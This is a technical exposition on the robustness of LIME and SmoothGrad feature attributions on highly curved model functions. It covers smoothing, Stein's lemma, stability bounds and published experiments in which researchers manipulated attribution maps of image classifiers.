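# Robustness of perturbation-based feature attributions on highly curved model functions

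## Attributions, sampling and curvature: the background

A feature attribution scores each input of a machine-learning model by how much it mattered to one particular prediction. If a model predicts that a patient has the flu, the attribution might give sneezing and headache positive scores and the absence of fatigue a negative one. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) used this example to introduce LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), now among the most widely used attribution methods. LIME computes the scores by running the model on many altered copies of the input. SmoothGrad, a method from 2017, uses the model's slopes at many altered copies. Both methods are perturbation-based, or sampling-based, in this sense, although some authors reserve "perturbation-based" for LIME and class SmoothGrad with the gradient methods.

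The scores can change a great deal when the input hardly changes. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) imagine a clinician who relies on an attribution to decide where to take a biopsy. A second image looks identical and has the same diagnosis, but its attribution highlights a different part of the tissue. No correct scores exist to compare them with, because there are d unknown scores and only one prediction to divide among them, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*. One can still work out what each method computes and why its scores change.

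### The model as a function

We treat the model as a function f that takes d numbers and returns one. For a photograph, the d numbers are pixel values. If the model scores many classes, f is the score of the class being explained.

The gradient ∇f(x) is the vector of slopes of f at the input x. Its i-th entry is the rate at which the output changes as feature i increases and the other features stay fixed. The Hessian ∇²f(x) is the d-by-d matrix of second derivatives, which are the rates at which those slopes change. The curvature of f at x is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian, which equals the fastest rate at which the gradient can change as x moves in a straight line.

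A function of two features is enough to show all of this:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + 0.1 cos(20x₂)

Its gradient is (2, −2 sin(20x₂)). Its Hessian has a single non-zero entry, −40 cos(20x₂), so the curvature is never more than 40. The inputs A = (1, 0.05) and B = (1, −0.05) are 0.1 apart, and the output is 2.054 at both. The gradient is (2, −1.68) at A and (2, 1.68) at B, so raising the second feature a little lowers the output at A and raises it at B, at the same rate. The cosine term never shifts the output by more than 0.1 in either direction, but it reverses the sign of the second feature's slope between A and B.

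The gradient is the simplest attribution. Near x, the function is approximately f(x) plus the gradient times the step away from x, so each component of the gradient is the local coefficient of its feature.

### How LIME and SmoothGrad compute their scores

LIME builds a local coefficient for each feature without using derivatives. In outline:

1. Draw N perturbed copies z of the input x. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues delete random words; for images, they grey out random patches; for numerical features, one can add random noise.
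2. Query the model for its output f(z) at every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance D from x, by the formula exp(−D²/w²), where w is the kernel width.
4. Fit a linear model to the outputs by weighted least squares, usually with a cap on the number of features, and report its coefficients as the scores.

Only step 2 uses the model, so LIME works on any model that returns an output, but it requires many queries. With 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a forest of 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes to explain one prediction of an image network.

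SmoothGrad needs a model with gradients, and is shorter:

1. Make n noisy copies of x by adding Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ to every feature.
2. Compute the gradient of f at each copy.
3. Average the n gradients.

The sampling scale σ is the width of the neighbourhood from which the copies come. The average in step 3 keeps the signs of the gradients. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) also discusses a version that averages their absolute values, which has different mathematical properties.

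Smilkov and colleagues proposed the method in *SmoothGrad* (2017) because maps of an image classifier's gradient over the pixels were noisy, with bright specks all over the image, many of them on regions that seemed irrelevant to a human viewer. They suggested that the gradient may fluctuate sharply at small scales, so that its value at x is partly accidental and an average over nearby points is more meaningful. They recommended noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of the input values, and saw little change in the maps beyond 50 samples. They also conceded that the noisy maps might faithfully describe what the network does, which matters a good deal when the function is strongly curved.

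Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe both LIME and SmoothGrad as ways of fitting a linear model to f over a chosen neighbourhood, with LIME matching f's outputs there and SmoothGrad matching its gradients. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, study C-LIME, a simplified LIME for continuous features whose scores agree with SmoothGrad's on average.

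### Stability and faithfulness

Write a(x) for the attribution at x. Its stability constant L is the largest value that the ratio

‖a(x) − a(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

takes over all pairs of inputs x and x′, where the bars denote ordinary Euclidean length. Mathematicians call L the Lipschitz constant of a. A small L means that nearby inputs must receive similar scores. In the example, the gradients at A and B differ by 3.37 over a distance of 0.1, a ratio of about 34. The largest ratio over all pairs is 40, which pairs very close to x₂ = 0 approach.

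Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, prefer a local version that compares x only with inputs inside a small ball around it, since there is no reason to expect similar explanations for very different inputs. In such a ball around a photograph of a dog, they found an altered photograph that most people could not tell from the original. The network gave the breed almost the same probability for both (0.7308 and 0.7307), but the gradient maps were remarkably different. They use the constant to compare methods and do not name a value that would be good enough everywhere.

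One argument for stability is that readers may use an attribution at one input to draw conclusions about similar inputs, and those conclusions fail if the scores there are different. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) makes the stronger claim that a single explanation at a single point supports no conclusion about the model unless one also knows that the model is simple or that the explanation is locally stable.

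A method that returned the same scores for every input would be perfectly stable, with L = 0, but worthless. An attribution must therefore also be faithful, which means that it must describe what the model does. Faithfulness can be defined in two ways that are not equivalent on curved functions.

Faithfulness at the point compares the scores with ∇f(x). By this standard the gradient is perfect by definition. Faithfulness over a neighbourhood compares them with the changes in output that follow from steps of some stated size. Ribeiro and colleagues had this in mind when they required an explanation to match the model's behaviour in the vicinity of the input. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, turned the idea into a number, infidelity. For a random step ε it is the average of

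( ε·a(x) − [f(x + ε) − f(x)] )²

or the squared gap between the change in output that the scores imply and the change that occurs. If the steps run along one feature at a time and shrink towards zero, the scores with the least infidelity approach the gradient, so the two meanings merge at very small distances.

At larger distances they do not. For input A, with Gaussian steps of standard deviation 0.1 in both features, scores equal to the gradient, (2, −1.68), miss the actual change in output by 0.167 (the square root of the infidelity). The best possible scores for steps of this size, (2, −0.23), miss by 0.081, and setting the second score to zero raises this only to 0.084. The second feature affects the output over this neighbourhood, but no linear function captures how. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that a faithful linear explanation may not exist where a model is highly non-linear even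 close to the input. Whether an explanation is faithful also depends on the neighbourhood, so Han and colleagues call it futile to search for a best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood.

### Why two attributions differ

When two runs of a sampling-based method give different scores, there are three possible causes, and each calls for a different response.

The model's gradient may have changed between the two inputs, as it does between A and B. The exact slopes there are −1.68 and 1.68, with no sampling involved, so any attribution that is faithful at each point must also differ. Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate the same situation with a classifier whose decision boundary has many bends. A small step past a bend turns the gradient from the direction of one feature to that of the other, while the predicted class stays the same.

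Smoothing may have mixed in slopes from other regions. With σ = 0.1, the noisy copies of A spread over more than one full wave of the cosine. Positive and negative slopes largely cancel, so with unlimited samples SmoothGrad gives a second score of −0.23, compared with −1.68 for the gradient. This difference is a bias if the goal is to recover the gradient at A, but the infidelity calculation showed that −0.23 is the best score over the neighbourhood.

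Finally, the random samples may have differed. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) calls LIME unstable by design, because every call draws a new set of points. SmoothGrad has the same property. In repeated runs at A on the same model, with σ = 0.1 and 50 samples, the second score varies around −0.23 with a standard deviation of about 0.20, and is positive in roughly one run in eight.

Taking more samples fixes only the last of these problems. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, treat SmoothGrad as a random-sampling estimate of the gradient of a smoothed function f_σ, whose value at x is the average of f over noisy copies of x. As the number of samples n grows, the estimate converges to the gradient of f_σ rather than the gradient of f.

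Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, found that LIME's explanations depend on both the sampling width and the random draw. They generated data with eight features from a decision tree with six leaves. The tree used a few features to sort the data into leaves, and within each leaf three features decided the label. They trained a random forest on these data and ran LIME 100 times on one point per leaf, recording the three features it selected each time. The selections varied from run to run. At the default sampling width, LIME mostly picked the features that sorted the data, even in leaves where other features decided the label. When the team cut the width to a tenth for a point in one such leaf, LIME picked the three features that decided the label there. A random forest differs from a smooth model because it is a step function, whose gradient is zero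 almost everywhere, but for both kinds of model a wider sample makes the explanation describe a larger region.

If the analyst runs SmoothGrad once at A and once at B with the settings above, smoothing shrinks the gap between the true slopes from 3.37 to 0.46, and the two random draws scatter that smaller gap by about 0.28. A single comparison of the two outputs cannot separate these effects.

### Smooth does not mean nearly linear

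A function is smooth if its derivatives exist; to have a gradient and a Hessian, it only needs to be twice differentiable. Smoothness doesn't limit how large the derivatives can be. The example function has derivatives of every order at every point, yet its gradient reverses within 0.1.

In practice, many neural networks use the ReLU function, max(0, x), which has a kink at zero and therefore no second derivative there. A common smooth replacement is softplus, log(1 + exp(βx))/β. With β = 1, its slope rises only from 0.495 to 0.505 between x = −0.02 and x = 0.02. With β = 100, the slope rises from 0.12 to 0.88 over the same interval, and the second derivative at zero is 25, so the function is still smooth but behaves almost like ReLU. Ghorbani and colleagues used this resemblance to search for images with misleading attributions. The search needed second derivatives, which a ReLU network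 does not usefully provide, so they replaced ReLU with softplus during the search. The images they found also had misleading attributions in the original network. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) treats rounding off the kinks and reducing the curvature as separate measures.

Curvature is different from steepness. The function 1000x₁ is steep, but its gradient is the same everywhere, so a gradient attribution of it is perfectly stable. The function 0.001 cos(200x₂) is nearly flat, with slopes never above 0.2, but its curvature reaches 40. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) note in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* that the Hessian is zero everywhere only if the function is linear. They also point out that multiplying a function by ten multiplies its Hessian by ten without making the function any less linear, so they divide the size of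 the Hessian by the length of the gradient when they compare models.

Whether a function counts as nearly linear also depends on the length of the step. Over a step of length r, the gap between f and its straight-line approximation is at most half the largest curvature times r². If the largest curvature is 40, this bound is 0.002 for a step of 0.01, which is negligible for most purposes, but 0.2 for a step of 0.1, which equals the peak-to-trough range of the cosine term in the example.

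## What LIME and SmoothGrad compute on a smooth function

Agarwal and colleagues proved that C-LIME, which uses only the outputs of f, gives the same scores as SmoothGrad when both draw many samples from the same Gaussian distribution. The proof yields an explicit formula for the scores, which leads to a second formula for how they change as the input moves.

### C-LIME

C-LIME is LIME with most of its options removed. It draws perturbed copies of x from a Gaussian centred on x, weights them equally, and fits a linear model by ordinary least squares. It omits the standard LIME software's default binning of numerical features, and it does not limit the number of features or penalise large coefficients.

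With d features, nearly every Gaussian sample lies about σ√d from x, and for large d the samples are spread almost uniformly over a sphere of that radius. *SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2023) uses this fact to choose its noise. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, so the samples lie about 388σ from x. Agarwal and colleagues argue that distance weights are unnecessary with Gaussian samples because these already tend to fall near x, which is reasonable for a handful of features but misleading for an image. The proof does not depend on this argument, so it holds in any number of dimensions.

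### The least-squares weights

The symbol a, without an argument, denotes one random sample from N(x, Σ), the Gaussian distribution with mean x and covariance matrix Σ. Usually Σ = σ²I, which adds independent noise of standard deviation σ to each feature, but any invertible Σ works. E[·] is the average over samples, and cov(a, f(a)) is the vector whose i-th entry is the covariance between feature i and the output.

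With unlimited samples, C-LIME chooses the weights w and the intercept b that minimise

E[(w·a + b − f(a))²]

1. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives b = E[f(a)] − w·x.
2. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives E[aaᵀ]w + bx = E[a f(a)].
3. Substituting the first result into the second gives (E[aaᵀ] − xxᵀ)w = E[a f(a)] − x E[f(a)].
4. The matrix on the left is Σ and the vector on the right is cov(a, f(a)), so w = Σ⁻¹cov(a, f(a)).

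When Σ = σ²I, the score of feature i is its covariance with the output, divided by σ². The four steps so far work for any sampling distribution with mean x and covariance Σ, not only a Gaussian.

### Stein's lemma and the average gradient

With unlimited samples, SmoothGrad returns E[∇f(a)]. Stein's lemma, a standard result about Gaussian variables, connects this average to the covariance above:

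cov(a, f(a)) = Σ E[∇f(a)]

The lemma follows from integration by parts. Let p be the density of N(x, Σ). Its gradient is ∇p(a) = −Σ⁻¹(a − x)p(a), and therefore

E[∇f(a)] = ∫ ∇f(a) p(a) da
= −∫ f(a) ∇p(a) da
= Σ⁻¹ ∫ (a − x) f(a) p(a) da
= Σ⁻¹cov(a, f(a))

The second line moves the derivative from f to the density. The boundary terms vanish because the Gaussian density decays much faster than any ordinary model output grows. The last line is the vector that least squares produced, which completes the proof.

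We can check this with f(x) = x² at x = 1. Each sample is a = 1 + σz, where z is a standard Gaussian variable. SmoothGrad averages the gradient at the samples, 2 + 2σz, and gets 2. C-LIME divides the covariance of f(a) and a by the variance of a, which is σ². Since f(a) = 1 + 2σz + σ²z² and z and z² are uncorrelated, the covariance is 2σ², so C-LIME also gives 2, whatever the value of σ.

The intercept does depend on σ. The tangent to the curve at x = 1 is 2a − 1, while C-LIME fits the line 2a − 1 + σ². The fitted line has the tangent's slope but lies σ² too high, because it passes through the average output around x instead of through f(x).

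A quadratic is an unusually easy case because its gradient is linear, so symmetric noise averages out. For f(x) = x³ at x = 1, both methods return 3 + 3σ², which approaches the true gradient of 3 only as σ goes to zero.

### The smoothed function

Both results are the slopes of the smoothed function f_σ, which in symbols is

f_σ(x) = E[f(x + σz)]

where z is now a vector of independent standard Gaussian variables. Differentiating inside the average gives

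∇f_σ(x) = E[∇f(x + σz)]

which is SmoothGrad with unlimited samples. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) had already established this for SmoothGrad, and the equivalence theorem extends it to C-LIME. For x², the smoothed function is x² + σ², which accounts for the raised line.

Zhou and colleagues use a general rule about convolutions to explain why SmoothGrad and C-LIME agree. Averaging f over noise convolves it with the noise density, and the derivative of a convolution can be computed by differentiating either function. SmoothGrad differentiates f, while C-LIME in effect differentiates the Gaussian density and so needs no derivatives of f.

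For the running example, f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + 0.1 cos(20x₂), the smoothed function is

f_σ(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + 0.1 exp(−200σ²) cos(20x₂)

Smoothing shrinks the wave but does not change the linear term. At σ = 0.1 the wave keeps 13.5 per cent of its height, which is why the second score at A changes from −1.68 to −0.23. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) describes taking the gradient as amplifying high frequencies, and averaging over perturbations as suppressing them. Here the gradient turns a wave of height 0.1 into slopes of up to 2, and smoothing cuts those slopes to at most 0.27.

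The formula also implies that the scores are linear in f, so a feature's score for a sum of models is the sum of its scores for the individual models. If f depends on x only through one weighted sum of the features, as in logistic regression, the scores are proportional to those weights at every input. Changing the input can then change the overall size of the attribution, but not the relative importance of two features.

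### How the scores change with the input

Differentiating once more gives the rate at which the attribution changes:

∇²f_σ(x) = E[∇²f(x + σz)]

For a small step h in the input, the attribution changes by approximately the averaged Hessian times h. With unlimited samples, the stability constant L of both methods is therefore the largest curvature of f_σ anywhere. Agarwal and colleagues instead bound L using σ and the maximum length of the gradient.

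In the running example, the only non-zero entry of the averaged Hessian is −40 exp(−200σ²) cos(20x₂). At σ = 0.1 its size is at most 5.4, compared with 40 for the original function, because positive and negative second derivatives within the sampled region cancel. For x², the second derivative is 2 everywhere, so the averaged Hessian is 2 at every σ and smoothing adds no stability.

The identity requires a gradient that does not jump, so it fails for ReLU networks. As Torop and colleagues point out, these networks are piecewise linear, so their Hessian is zero almost everywhere and the averaged Hessian is zero too. The attribution still changes with the input. For f(x) = max(0, x), SmoothGrad rises from near 0 to near 1 as x passes through zero, at a rate of 0.4/σ at the kink. The smoothed function still has derivatives of every order, but averaging the Hessian of f misses the kinks' contribution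 to the smoothed function's Hessian.

Torop and colleagues recover that contribution by applying Stein's lemma to the gradient. They average the matrices δ∇f(x + δ)ᵀ/σ² over the noise δ = σz and prove that this average is the Hessian of f_σ for any function with bounded slopes, including a ReLU network. Like SmoothGrad, the calculation needs only first derivatives.

They tested this on a six-layer ReLU network that had memorised a toy function of two features. The toy function's mixed second derivative was 5, 3, 12 and −10 in the four quadrants, with a mean of 2.5. At the origin, their estimate stayed near 2.5 for every noise variance they tried above about 0.003. When they instead replaced each ReLU with softplus, the mixed derivative reached 2.5 only briefly as they varied the sharpness parameter β. A softplus network is only a rough substitute for f_σ, because smoothing over the input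 weights the surroundings evenly and rounding off each unit separately does not.

### What the equivalence requires

Least squares works for any sampling distribution, but Stein's lemma needs Gaussian noise. For x³ at x = 1 with uniform noise of variance σ², the average gradient is still 3 + 3σ², but the least-squares slope is now 3 + 1.8σ². Zhou and colleagues design gradient-smoothing methods with several non-Gaussian kernels. Each method estimates the gradient of a smoothed function, but least squares on samples from the same kernel generally gives different scores.

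The function must also have no jumps. Agarwal and colleagues state the theorem for any function, and the version of Stein's lemma they cite requires only that the partial derivatives exist almost everywhere and have a finite average size. A step function that is 0 below zero and 1 above it meets both conditions. Its gradient is zero everywhere except at the step, so SmoothGrad returns 0, while C-LIME at x = 0 with σ = 0.1 returns 4.0. The exact condition is absolute continuity along almost every straight line, which excludes jumps. Differentiable models and ReLU networks meet it, but decision trees and random forests do not. For trees and forests, C-LIME still gives the gradient of f_σ, but SmoothGrad gives nothing useful.

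Distance weights are less of an obstacle than they appear. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, show that one can always absorb the weights into the sampling distribution: weighted regression on one set of samples has the same limit as unweighted regression on samples from a narrower distribution. If the samples are Gaussian with scale σ and the weights are LIME's exp(−D²/w²), where w is the kernel width, the narrower distribution is also Gaussian. Its scale s satisfies

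1/s² = 1/σ² + 2/w²

With σ = 0.1 and w = 0.1, s is 0.058. Weighted C-LIME then gives the second feature at A a score of −0.86, compared with −0.23 without weights. SmoothGrad gives the same score if its noise has scale 0.058. The two methods are still equivalent when compared at the effective scale s rather than the nominal σ.

A ridge penalty, which adds λ times the squared length of the weights to the quantity that C-LIME minimises, does change the result. It adds λw to the left side of step 2, and the solution becomes

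w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹cov(a, f(a))

With Σ = σ²I, each LIME score is the SmoothGrad score multiplied by σ²/(σ² + λ). This changes the sizes of the scores but not their signs or order. With λ = 0.01, the penalty halves the scores at σ = 0.1 and leaves only 1 per cent of them at σ = 0.01. It reduces how much the attribution changes with the input by the same factor, although the model is no less curved. If the noise differs between features, the scores of those with less noise shrink more, which can change the order.

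LIME and SmoothGrad agree only in the limit of many samples. With a finite number, they can give different scores even on the same perturbed copies, because SmoothGrad averages the function's gradients at those copies, while LIME fits a linear model to its outputs.

### The experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested how soon the two methods agree on three classification tasks:

- 1,000 simulated points with two features, in two overlapping clusters.
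- Records of 10,503 Polish companies with 15 features, where the task is to predict bankruptcy.
- Records of 12,330 visits to an online shop with 11 features, where the task is to predict a purchase.

For each task, they trained a network with two hidden layers of ten units and ELU activations. ELU resembles ReLU, but its slope has no jump, so the theorem applies. They ran both methods on every test input with σ² = 1 and averaged the L1 distance between the two attributions (the sum of the absolute differences between their scores).

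The distance fell as the number of perturbations grew. On all three tasks, the methods agreed from about 100 perturbations, far fewer than the team's theoretical bounds require. On the bankruptcy data, the methods needed more perturbations to agree for a network trained for only 16 epochs (86 per cent accuracy) than for the fully trained one (96 per cent).

Since the theorem guarantees agreement in the limit, the experiment is mainly evidence about how quickly the two methods converge, and only for small networks whose curvature the team did not report. On a strongly curved function, 100 samples can be too few. In the running example at σ = 0.1, going from 50 samples to 100 only lowers the standard deviation of the second SmoothGrad score at A from 0.20 to 0.14, still more than half the size of the score. The experiment also used wide noise. The team had scaled the features of the two real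 datasets to a standard deviation of one, so with σ = 1 the samples spread as far around each input as the data did around their mean, and the two methods agreed on the slope of a heavily smoothed model.

### How later work uses the result

Tan and colleagues rederive the equivalence in a general framework that defines a method by its sampling distribution, loss and penalty. SmoothGrad is the case with Gaussian noise, squared error and no penalty, and the plain gradient is its limit as σ goes to zero. They also propose versions of LIME with Laplace and uniform noise. These are also local regressions, but the proof does not apply to them.

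Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, likewise group SmoothGrad and LIME together as local approximations. They contrast this family with SHAP and Integrated Gradients, whose scores must add up to the difference between the model's output at x and its average output over a set of baseline inputs. For sufficiently flexible models, they prove that a user of these methods may do no better than random guessing on questions such as whether raising a feature raises the output. The proof does not apply to the gradient of f_σ, because its components need not add up to that difference. However, local methods are known to produce scores that can mislead about changes that reach outside the sampled neighbourhood.

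Han and colleagues accept the equivalence for C-LIME but treat ordinary LIME differently. When LIME switches features on and off instead of adding noise, its linear model takes zeros and ones as inputs while f takes continuous values, so in their view the linear model does not approximate f in the strict sense. The methods differ even when f is linear. If f(x) = 3x and x = 2, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the weight, 3, whereas LIME with on-off features and a baseline of zero returns 6, the weight times the input.

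The same division appeared in World Health Organization data, where the task was to predict a country's life expectancy from 20 features. On a neural network with three hidden layers, SmoothGrad's scores were close to the plain gradient, while LIME's were close to those of SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A result about C-LIME therefore applies to SmoothGrad, but doesn't necessarily apply to the version of LIME that most people use.

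## Why a faithful attribution changes when the input changes

Changes in the gradient show how much every other attribution must change to stay faithful at the point, because the gradient involves no sampling or smoothing.

### How far the gradient moves in a small step

When the input moves from x to x + δ, the gradient changes by

∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇²f(x + tδ) δ dt

which is the average Hessian along the straight line between the two inputs, multiplied by the step. If the Hessian hardly varies along that line, the change is approximately ∇²f(x)δ.

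For the wave function from the earlier sections, 2x₁ + 0.1 cos(20x₂), the approximation is close only when the step is short. At A = (1, 0.05), the second derivative with respect to x₂ is −21.6. For a step of −0.01 in x₂, the approximation gives a change in slope of 0.22, and the actual change is 0.25. For the step of −0.1 that leads to B, the approximation gives 2.2, but the actual change is 3.4 because the curvature rises to 40 halfway between the two inputs.

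The direction of the step matters too: changing x₁ by any amount leaves the gradient of this function as it was.

### Two inputs with different leading features

In the wave function, one slope changes sign. A product of two features shows a different effect, in which the features exchange places:

f(x₁, x₂) = 10x₁x₂

The function's gradient is (10x₂, 10x₁), so the slope along each feature is ten times the value of the other feature. The gradient is therefore (0.2, 1.0) at the input P = (0.10, 0.02) and (1.0, 0.2) at the input Q = (0.02, 0.10).

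| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Gradient | (0.2, 1.0) | (1.0, 0.2) |
| Output after raising feature 1 by 0.01 | 0.022 | 0.030 |
| Output after raising feature 2 by 0.01 | 0.030 | 0.022 |

Inputs P and Q are only 0.113 apart, and the model gives them the same output. Yet feature 2 has five times the slope of feature 1 at P, and the ratio is reversed at Q. The last two rows use only model outputs, so readers can confirm the switch by querying the model, without relying on the gradient.

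The Hessian of this function is the same everywhere, with 10 in both off-diagonal entries and zeros on the diagonal, so ∇²f(x)δ gives the exact change in the gradient for steps of any length. The step from P to Q is (−0.08, 0.08), and the gradient changes by (0.8, −0.8), which has length 1.131. This is ten times the length of the step, and the ratio is the same for every step. Some steps leave the ranking unchanged. Moving from P straight away from the origin to (0.20, 0.04) doubles the gradient to (0.4, 2.0), and feature 2 still has five times the score of feature 1.

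The switch also occurs with larger steps, because the function is linear in each feature while the other stays fixed. At P, for example, raising feature 2 by 0.5 adds 0.5 to the output, while raising feature 1 by 0.5 adds only 0.1. With unlimited samples, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the gradients in the table at any sampling scale σ.

### A lower limit on the change

An attribution need not equal the gradient to be useful, so suppose that a(x) only comes within a distance ε of it, both at x and at x′. It makes no difference which method produced the scores. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the two gradients is no longer than the detour through the two attributions:

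‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x′)‖ ≤ ‖∇f(x) − a(x)‖ + ‖a(x) − a(x′)‖ + ‖a(x′) − ∇f(x′)‖

The first and last terms on the right are at most ε each. Moving them to the left gives

‖a(x) − a(x′)‖ ≥ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x′)‖ − 2ε

For P and Q with ε = 0.1, the attribution must change by at least 0.93, so its stability constant L must be at least 8.2.

The same inequality turns a promise of stability into a minimum error. If the attribution has stability constant L, the middle term is at most L‖x − x′‖. The two errors then add up to at least ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x′)‖ − L‖x − x′‖, and at one of the two inputs the error is at least half of that:

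max error ≥ ½ ( ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x′)‖ − L‖x − x′‖ )

With L = 1, any attribution differs from the gradient by at least 0.51 at P or at Q, where the gradient has length 1.02. The scores (0.56, 0.64) at P and (0.64, 0.56) at Q achieve this minimum. They rank the right feature first at each input, but the two scores are nearly equal when the true ratio is five to one. With L = 0, the best choice is (0.6, 0.6) at both inputs, with an error of 0.57. This is also the distance from either gradient to the nearest pair of equal scores, so any attribution with a smaller error at both inputs must rank a different feature first at P than at Q.

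The inequality gives no information about pairs of inputs whose gradients differ by less than 2ε. In the wave function, the second slope always lies between −2 and 2, so the constant scores (2, 0) are never more than 2 away from the gradient, but an error of 2 is as large as the slope itself. SmoothGrad at σ = 0.1 falls between the gradient and these constant scores. Its scores at A and B differ by 0.46, compared with 3.37 for the gradient, and its error at each input is 1.46, half the difference between those two numbers. No attribution that changes this little between A and B could have a smaller maximum error on the pair.

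The proof still holds if ∇f is replaced with any other vector that the scores are meant to match, such as the best linear fit over a stated neighbourhood. ε sets how closely the attribution must then follow that vector. The choice of target matters in practice. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) starts from the finding that different ways of measuring faithfulness disagree.

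### Turning along a surface of constant output

P and Q lie on the curve x₁x₂ = 0.002, along which the output is 0.02. With d features, the inputs that share an output form a surface of d − 1 dimensions. Moving along this surface does not change the output, so the gradient is perpendicular to the surface at every point and must change direction as the surface bends.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made this precise. They divided the gradient by its length,

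n(x) = ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖

which preserves the relative scores of the features and discards their overall size. Let the input move along the surface at unit speed in the direction u. The rate at which n turns is then the part of ∇²f(x)u that lies within the surface, divided by ‖∇f(x)‖. Differential geometry has a name for the rates that belong to the surface's own principal directions: they are its principal curvatures. Up to a sign, they are the eigenvalues of the Hessian restricted to directions within the surface, divided by the length of the gradient.

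Adding up the turning along the shortest path on the surface gives their bound:

‖n(x) − n(x′)‖ ≤ |λ_max| d_S(x, x′)

Here λ_max is the principal curvature of largest absolute value on the relevant piece of the surface, and d_S is the length of the shortest path that stays on that piece. The gradient must not come arbitrarily close to zero there.

On the curve through P and Q, the principal curvature is 3.8 at both inputs and peaks at 15.8 midway between them. The path along the curve has length 0.123, slightly more than the straight-line distance of 0.113. The bound on the change in the normalised gradient is 1.94, while the actual change is 1.11, a turn of 67 degrees. The bound is loose because it applies the peak curvature to the whole path. It excludes almost nothing here, since two unit vectors can never differ by more than 2.

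Because the principal curvatures are divided by the gradient's length, multiplying f by a constant doesn't change them. Where the gradient is short, a Hessian of ordinary size can change the gradient's direction very quickly. On the curve where 10x₁x₂ equals 0.0002, close to the origin, the principal curvature peaks at 158, although the curvature of f is still 10. A display that shows only relative importance can therefore be much less stable than the raw gradient.

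Dombrowski and colleagues also noted that two inputs on a strongly folded surface can be close in a straight line but far apart along the surface. Because the bound grows with the length of the path along the surface, it then allows a large change even if the curvature is moderate.

This is an upper limit, so low curvature guarantees stability, but the attribution need not change where curvature is high. The triangle inequality, by contrast, shows that every faithful attribution has to change between two inputs whose gradients differ. The theorem also applies only to smooth networks. In a ReLU network, the surfaces of constant output consist of flat pieces that meet at kinks, where the curvature is infinite and the bound sets no limit. For networks built from softplus units, the team showed that λ_max is at most proportional to the sharpness of the units, and therefore proposed softer units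 as a remedy.

### What happened on image networks

Dombrowski and colleagues also tested how much an attacker could change the attribution. They picked two images at random from ImageNet and computed the attribution map of one as a target. They then altered the other image by gradient descent to minimise the squared distance between its map and the target plus a multiple of the squared change in the network's outputs. They did this for 100 images with each of six attribution methods, on the VGG-16 image classifier.

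In one example, the map for a photograph of a dog was changed into the map for a cat. In another, the map became a line of text saying the explanation had been manipulated. The altered images looked almost the same as the originals, all kept their class, and the outputs typically changed by about 0.001. Results for the gradient were comparable on three other network designs. Averaging with SmoothGrad largely restored the original maps, and SmoothGrad was also harder to manipulate when attacked directly.

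For the plain gradient, the maps before and after were both exact, so the whole change came from the network. This argument does not cover the other methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation, for instance, passes scores backwards through the network by its own rules, so its map could change for reasons unrelated to the slopes of f.

The attacker in these experiments searched for the worst change, but Ghorbani and colleagues had also tried random changes. They randomly raised or lowered every pixel in 512 correctly classified ImageNet images by 8 intensity levels. For all three attribution methods they tested, on average less than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels were still in the top 1,000 afterwards. Changes of the same size found by search altered the attributions more. One moved the highlighted region from a correctly classified truck to a cloud above it.

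Random noise, however, mostly rearranged scores within small areas and left the overall shape of the maps largely unchanged. This rearrangement appears as a large change when measured by a count of the top 1,000 pixels. The maps would often still have pointed a reader to the same part of the photograph, though not to the same individual pixels.

To explain why such faint changes suffice, Ghorbani and colleagues analysed a single unit, f(x) = g(w·x), where w is a vector of weights and g a curved function of one variable. Its gradient is g′(w·x)w. A step δ changes every score by the same relative amount, approximately

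(w·δ) g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

If each feature can move by at most ε, w·δ is largest when every feature moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. It then equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For a weight vector of length one with d equal entries, that sum is √d, which is 10 for 100 features and about 388 for a colour image with 150,528. The same per-feature limit therefore allows a larger effect as the number of features grows.

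The effect grows with d because the step is measured per feature. Moving d features by ε each is a step of Euclidean length ε√d, so a change that is imperceptible in each pixel can be long overall. When the step is measured by its Euclidean length, as in the stability constant, the effect does not grow with d. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) works through the same one-unit model and finds that the gradient changes by at most the largest value of |g″| times ‖w‖² times the distance between the inputs.

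A single unit cannot explain the altered maps, though, because its relative scores never change, and Ghorbani and colleagues normalised their maps to show only relative scores. The ranking can change only if the model has at least two units with different weights. The function 10x₁x₂ has two such units, since it equals 2.5(x₁ + x₂)² − 2.5(x₁ − x₂)².

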